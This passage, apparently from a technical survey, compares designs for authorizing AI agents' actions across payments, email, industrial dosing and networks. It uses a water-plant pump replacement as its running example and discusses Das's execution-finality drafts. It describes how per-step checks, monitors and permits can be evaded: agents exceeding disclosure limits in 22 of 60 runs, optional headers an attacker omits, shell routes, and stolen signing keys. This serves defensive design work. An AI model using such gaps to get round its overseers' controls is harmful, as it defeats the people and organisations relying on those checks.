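Every change in authority advances a counter called the epoch. In the paper's example, a trading order authorized in epoch 41 is waiting in a queue when new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit and starts epoch 42. The enforcement point rejects the order even though nobody has edited a policy.

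ACCA also records which evidence each permission depends on. In the pump replacement, the storm affects only the dosing permission, so the agent can keep paying suppliers. But if the plant replaces the agent's language model, the evidence behind all six permissions may lapse at once. Six separate authorization systems would each have to be notified of the change. The evaluation covered only simulated trading, and the paper leaves the combined risk from several agents' permitted actions to future work.

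### The pump replacement as a whole

The plant might have the following rules, none of which a check on a single step can enforce.

| Rule | Relevant steps | What the checks must share |
|---|---|---|
| The repair costs at most 6,500 euros | Payment and web order | A running total |
| Whoever chooses a new supplier may not also pay it | Parts query and payment | Who made each decision |
| The dose may stay at 1.6 only while a new pump is on its way | Payment and setpoint | The status of the purchase |
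| A job with three or more exceptions goes to the manager | All six | Every exception, as first recorded |

The third rule can fail without any new action by the agent. Suppose the manager approves the lower dose until Friday, when the new pump should arrive, and the bank rejects the payment on Thursday. The setpoint is still within range and its approval hasn't expired, so only a component that tracks both the purchase and the dose can detect that the reason for the lower dose no longer holds. Wang's tests included a similar interruption, in which someone revoked permission after a refund but before the notification that should have followed. The revocation stopped the notification but didn't reverse the refund.

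The first three rules need only a few shared facts, so a budget ledger never has to receive the drawing. The fourth rule needs all six steps. The agent might choose a substitute model, send a drawing to a new recipient, pay a new supplier, save unconfirmed bank details, order from an unfamiliar site and lower the dose. Each domain would record one exception. The shared decision point also has to receive each exception before another component can clear it, or the count could be too low again.

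Harms of different kinds are harder to add up than costs in euros. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) proposes pricing each action by the loss that would remain after any recovery and charging that amount to a shared ledger. In its example, 50 purchasing agents may each order up to $50,000 of supplies, while their organization tolerates $250,000 of exposure in total. A price alert gives them all a reason to buy at once. Individual limits let the agents exceed the total by a factor of 2.4, but the shared ledger keeps them within it. To use this method, the plant would first have to put a price on a leaked drawing and on an hour of weak chlorination.

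A shared history can help human approvers too. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers review agents' proposed actions. Those who received only the exact details of the action approved 43.3% of unsafe requests. The rate was 32.5% with the user's original instructions and a chronological log added, and 24.2% with a summary of the combined consequence. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance.

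Tracking a running total can also prevent some excessive disclosures. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on Qwen3-30B on a calendar task with a limit on how much it could reveal overall. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although every step passed its own check. A guard that compared each action with the task's purpose left 20 violations, and one that tracked the total disclosed left none.

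Even with a complete record of all six steps, a decision point would miss some violations. One run can't show whether a secret influenced what the agent wrote, as with the delivery date in the message to the supplier. Pandey and colleagues had nine language models review such a case step by step, and eight never blocked the violation in 30 repetitions each. When the models could compare two runs that differed only in the secret, eight of the nine caught it every time. The plant could make this comparison in offline tests, but not during a real pump replacement, which happens only once.

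### The price of a shared view

A decision point that received all six steps in full would hold the plant's pipe layout, prices, bank details, agent notes and dosing data, so an intruder could get all of this from one place. Such records also grow quickly. CONTINUITY's prototype stores a full signed copy of the action and its context at each stage, so its evidence takes up about 8 kilobytes for one transition and 49 for twenty.

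The plant could share less by sending the ledger only an amount and the export check only a label and a digest, but then neither could apply a rule that depends on the withheld information. When Hossain and colleagues gave their monitor incomplete records, it detected 63.8% of the cumulative violations instead of 86.2%. It also blocked every action it couldn't assess, so agents completed only 76.7% of ordinary tasks.

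The computation causes little delay. Hossain and colleagues' check took a median of 24 milliseconds, and CONTINUITY's full cycle took about 7, excluding network and storage time. Waiting for a shared record could take much longer if the office and the treatment works lose their connection.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, avoid some of this waiting by dividing a budget into credits that only one worker can hold at a time. A worker that loses its connection can still spend the credits it holds, but no more. The plant could use this method to enforce a daily chlorine cap across three dosing lines during an outage, though one line might run out while another still had credits left. The rule about choosing and paying a supplier can't be divided into credits, so the payment would have to wait.

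*MasDrift* (2026) describes another alternative to a central lookup, in which delegated work carries a copy of the policy that each agent may narrow but never widen. This would work for a list of permitted recipients but not for a shared budget, because the copy doesn't include what other agents have spent since the work was delegated.

A single decision point also concentrates risk. A breakdown can stop all six kinds of work, and an attacker who takes it over can approve all six. CONTINUITY has a similar weak point. An attacker who steals the key for one stage can impersonate only that stage, but stealing the key for issuing root grants defeats every guarantee that depends on that key.

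ACCA proposes "central semantics, distributed enforcement", in which a central service works out the agent's current authority and separate enforcement points apply it at each sink. As in Morrison and Whiteside's design, the enforcement points may rely on a stored copy of that authority only for a limited time, so a long outage of the central service would still stop the work.

Wang's intersection rule suggests also keeping some limits outside the central service's control. The bank can set its own payment limit, the mail gateway can keep its own list of recipients, and the dosing controller can have its own interlock. An attacker who controlled the decision point could still set the dose to 1.1 and spend up to the bank's limit on the same afternoon, because each action is within its local limit.

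## One core with domain profiles, or a separate protocol for each domain

The bank's payment limit, the mail gateway's recipient list and the dosing interlock come from different industries and work without a shared message format. One way to authorize agents is to extend each industry's protocols. Another is to define a common core and add a profile for each domain that specifies its fields and checks.

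Sangam Das, an independent inventor, has written out the common-core approach at length. *The Missing Protocol Layer for the Agentic Internet* (Das, 2026) describes a pattern called execution finality and lists 23 related drafts that apply it to payments, industrial equipment, mobile networks and age-restricted content.

### The common pattern

The pump payment would go through five steps:

1. The agent's proposed payment becomes a "candidate act". Software can check it and queue it, but nothing may release it yet.
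2. A protected component, such as secure hardware or an isolated service, checks the payment against current policy and stores evidence of the result.
3. That component issues a permit for this payment at one particular sink.
4. The sink, which Das defines as the first boundary where the act would take effect, rebuilds the description of the payment from the data it is about to send. It compares the digest with the one in the permit.
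5. The sink uses up the permit and releases the payment in one indivisible step.

The last two steps closely resemble redeeming a grant in EBL-Core. The permit is stricter than AADP's, which works for anyone who holds it. Das calls the authority "non-bearer", meaning a copy is useless by itself. In the test software for Das's *Computation Is Not Authority* (2026), the holder must also prove it has a secret key.

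Das's *Execution Finality for Agentic AI* (2026) splits the checking between two protected components. When the system collects an input, one component records its source and purpose. The other checks the action before execution. The sink needs matching evidence from both, so an attacker who breaks into one can't automatically forge the other's evidence.

Das expects a bank and a power plant to share only the rule that nothing takes effect without valid permission for that exact act. Their messages, cryptography and policy languages could differ.

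### Tools, payments and equipment side by side

Three of Das's drafts cover actions that the plant's agent takes. *Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (2026) covers tool calls, *A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement* (2026) covers payments, and the industrial draft covers commands to equipment.

| | Tool calls | Payments | Industrial commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields for this domain | Agent, tool, kind of consequence | Amount, currency, payee, payment system | Zone, device, control point, value, units, operating mode |
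| Checks before the permit | Allowed tool, known destination, number of handovers between agents, source of the instruction | Mandate, blocked payees, amount ceiling | Operating mode, interlocks, work permit, range of values |
| Where the last check sits | Just before the tool runs | Just before the money moves | Just before the output changes |
| Lifetime of the sample permit | 9 seconds | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |

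Nine required fields have the same names in all three drafts, including an identifier, an expiry time, the policy version and the sink. Each draft also requires a digest and a responsible party, though under different names. The drafts therefore share 11 fields by function, out of 15 for tools, 16 for payments and 17 for equipment. These common fields can establish that a permit is current and belongs to this action, but the remaining fields are needed to judge whether a value is appropriate, such as whether 1.6 is a good dose.

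The basic failure rules are also the same. The sink refuses if the permit is missing, altered, expired, used up or meant for another sink, or if the live action has a different digest, and it never treats a timeout as permission.

Other rules change with the domain. A high-risk tool call based on untrusted text goes to a person or fails. After refusing a payment, the system locks the single-use number or budget state involved so nobody can try again with it. An industrial command fails if the device is under local control or locked out for maintenance, whatever the value. Das also leaves the fast inner control loops outside the profile.

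Even computing the digest requires domain-specific rules. Software must treat 150 and 150.00 euros as the same amount, usually by fixing the number of decimal places. For equipment, 1.5 bar and 150 kilopascals count as the same command only if the policy specifies converting the units before hashing.

Payments also need a better way to handle crashes. The tool and industrial drafts combine using the permit and producing the effect in one atomic step, which software generally can't guarantee when the effect happens on another company's server. The payment draft suggests writing "consumed and pending" first, then sending the money and writing "posted". A retry reads that record instead of paying again. But a record stuck at "pending" doesn't show whether the bank paid, so the plant would still need a recovery procedure like AID-Guard's.

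If the agent pays through a tool, both profiles apply, so one payment becomes two candidate acts, each with its own digest and sink. A bug in the payment code could still send the wrong amount if only the tool check applied. With only the payment check at that tool, the agent could contact the payment provider by another route.

### Where the copies disagree

Rewriting the core for each domain has introduced some differences that look accidental. In the tool draft's sample code, the sink checks that the policy and revocation versions are still current. The payment draft requires the same check, but its sample sink code omits it. A programmer who copied that code could let a payment through seconds after the plant revoked permission for it. The industrial draft requires the sink to recheck the interlocks for a queued command, but its sample code rechecks only the operating mode.

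The error codes clash as well. The industrial draft uses EF-031 when an interlock is blocking the command, while the mobile-network draft uses it when the permission's revocation status doesn't match. A monitoring program that received only the code from both systems couldn't distinguish a safety condition from a withdrawn permission. Das calls the codes illustrative, and the network draft proposes a central registry for them.

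Das's *tool_use Is Not invoke()* (2026) maps the tool-call formats of Anthropic, OpenAI and MCP onto the candidate act. It reuses the tool draft's schema and identifier but adds "COMPUTER_USE" to the permitted types of act, which software that strictly followed the original schema would reject. The tool, payment and industrial schemas also allow an "implementation-defined" canonical form for the digest, so two compliant programs could compute different digests for the same action.

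A more serious security problem is that the tool schema makes the instruction's source optional, although the defence against prompt injection depends on it. The field also holds only one type of source. If the message "Please deliver by Friday" came from both the user's request and the confidential maintenance report, the field couldn't record both sources or specify who may read them.

All these drafts date from August and September 2026 and have the same author. Separate companies writing profiles over several years would have many more chances to diverge, unless they shared one normative schema and a common set of tests.

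### Decisions too fast for a permit

The mobile-network profile extends the pattern furthest. *Execution-Finality for AI-Native 5G/6G and O-RAN* (Das, 2026) considers AI controllers that reallocate radio capacity. The network can change between the check and the effect, so each permit records the version of the network's layout and configuration. If the configuration moves from version 771 to 772 after the check, the sink rejects the change and requests a new validation.

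In Das's test, validation and the sink's check together took 0.68 milliseconds on average and less than about 1.2 milliseconds in 99% of runs, excluding network transport. That could be fast enough for controllers that work on a scale of 10 milliseconds to a second, but it is too slow to repeat for every low-level radio decision. For those decisions, Das would approve a range once, with a limit on extra capacity and an expiry time, and let local equipment check each decision against it.

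This is a sensible solution, but it amounts to a narrow standing permission. The tool, payment and industrial drafts also use preapproved ranges for speed, but their sinks must compare each action's digest and use up a permit. The fastest radio decisions skip those steps, so a core that covers these decisions can't require a single-use permit for every action.

Message size also matters. The readable versions of the candidate act, permit and sink request total about 3,600 bytes, of which the signature and digests at their centre take up only 160. Das recommends a compact format for constrained links, but that format would need its own translation from the readable one.

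### Tests, patents and standing

The main evidence is software that Das wrote. *Computation Is Not Authority* reports that the software passed all 58 of its own tests, most of which were built around an agent's 50-dollar refund. The tests changed details such as the destination, arguments and sink after the software had issued a permit, and the sink refused each altered action. These results suggest that the pattern can work, but they don't show that independent teams would implement it consistently across industries. Das acknowledges that the network profile hasn't been implemented in hardware or shown to work at the scale of a national carrier.

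The drafts mention pending patent applications. The payment profile's reference code has a non-commercial licence, and companies may need a separate patent licence to implement the profile commercially. Das promises fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms if the profile becomes an IETF standard. Even so, an industry satisfied with its own protocol would have little reason to take on the licensing cost to benefit others.

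All the drafts are individual documents with no formal IETF standing. The IETF's record for an August revision of *tool_use Is Not invoke()* lists no publication stream and no responsible area director. Das writes that no working group owns the payment problem and names six groups that might discuss the network profile or direct it elsewhere. The general draft includes questions for the IETF community about whether the gap is real and whether existing work already covers it. Das does not report a response from any working group.

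Two earlier projects also try to keep the common core small. Faramesh converts each proposed action into a canonical form before deciding whether to authorize it. OpenPort, the gateway on which Zhu and Wang's export certificates are built, handles domain differences in adapters. It turns writes into drafts for human review, so its clean result in Zhu and Wang's scripted test supports a cautious default more than it supports using one core across several domains.

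### Why industries keep their own protocols

Standards for agents are mostly developing by sector. AP2 has moved to the FIDO Alliance, MCP covers connections to tools, and Morrison and Whiteside built their command envelope around industrial security standards. Meta and Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, launched their Personal Agent Protocol without support for payments, so a purchase still needs a separate payment protocol.

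Liability is one reason for this. Card networks already have rules about disputed transactions, and a permit from the plant's decision point has no effect under those rules unless the networks choose to recognize it. Cards also have their own per-transaction check, a cryptogram that the payment chip can produce for one specific transaction. Das's general draft would keep that check and run an execution-finality check before it.

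A Modbus command to installed equipment is often just a number written to a register, with no place for a permit. Das puts the check in the gateway that produces the command, so the plant can keep its controllers. But a computer that can reach the controller directly can bypass the gateway. DNP3, another industrial protocol, already has separate "select" and "operate" steps, so a DNP3 profile mainly needs to ensure that nobody changes the value between the two steps.

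Parties in different domains also trust different authorities. In a mobile network with equipment from several vendors, Das would let the network operator control the root key for permits, but calls the question of who should control it one of the most important unresolved ones for real deployments. A card payment has no single operator in that position. The supplier, the wallet provider and the card issuer each have their own keys and their own reasons to refuse.

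### Weighing the two approaches

A common core saves the most work when many systems need to exchange decisions. If all six domains at the plant exchanged them directly, they would need 15 two-way translators, one for each pair. With a common format, they would need six. The real saving is smaller because most pairs have little to exchange. For example, the dosing system needs the new pump's delivery status but not the drawing's access labels.

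Das makes adoption easier by allowing a gradual rollout, which leaves gaps for a while. A payment provider could accept a permit in an optional web header and refuse the payment if it didn't match the permit. Requests without the header would work as before, so an attacker with the plant's token could leave the header out until the provider made it compulsory for the plant's account.

The need to cover every route favours a common core when an agent can produce the same effect in several ways. Das requires that each route, whether through MCP, a browser or a shell, either pass the check or be unable to produce the effect. A payment protocol's designers have less reason to consider the shell. Even with a common core, someone at the plant still has to find all the routes.

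Translation is a reason to prefer separate protocols, because a domain's own format can keep distinctions that a general one loses. Even the three tool formats are easy to mistranslate. OpenAI's format puts the arguments in a string, and two different strings can describe the same call. The host has to parse the string before computing the digest, or it could issue two usable permits for one action. MCP's request numbers can repeat on different servers, so they can't be used to identify actions. Separate protocols avoid much of this work, but a task that crosses domains still requires translation.

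A flaw in a shared component can affect every domain at once. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each implementation has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. With six independent implementations, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is

$$1-(1-0.05)^6 \approx 26.5\%$$

With one shared implementation, the chance of a flaw is 5%, but that flaw would affect all six domains. The expected number of affected domains is 0.3 whether the implementations are shared or separate. However, a shared flaw would make the failures coincide, and the plant could probably cope better with losing its payment system one year and its mail gateway another than with losing both, along with its dosing controls, on the same day.

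Real implementations aren't fully independent, because separate teams often use the same libraries. A shared component might also attract more reviewers and so have fewer flaws. But even if the code is perfect, an attacker who controls both the key that signs permits and the policy behind it can issue malicious permits that Das's sinks can't tell from genuine ones. The plant could keep one permit format but use separate keys for payments, email and dosing, so that stealing the payment key wouldn't let anyone change the chlorine dose.
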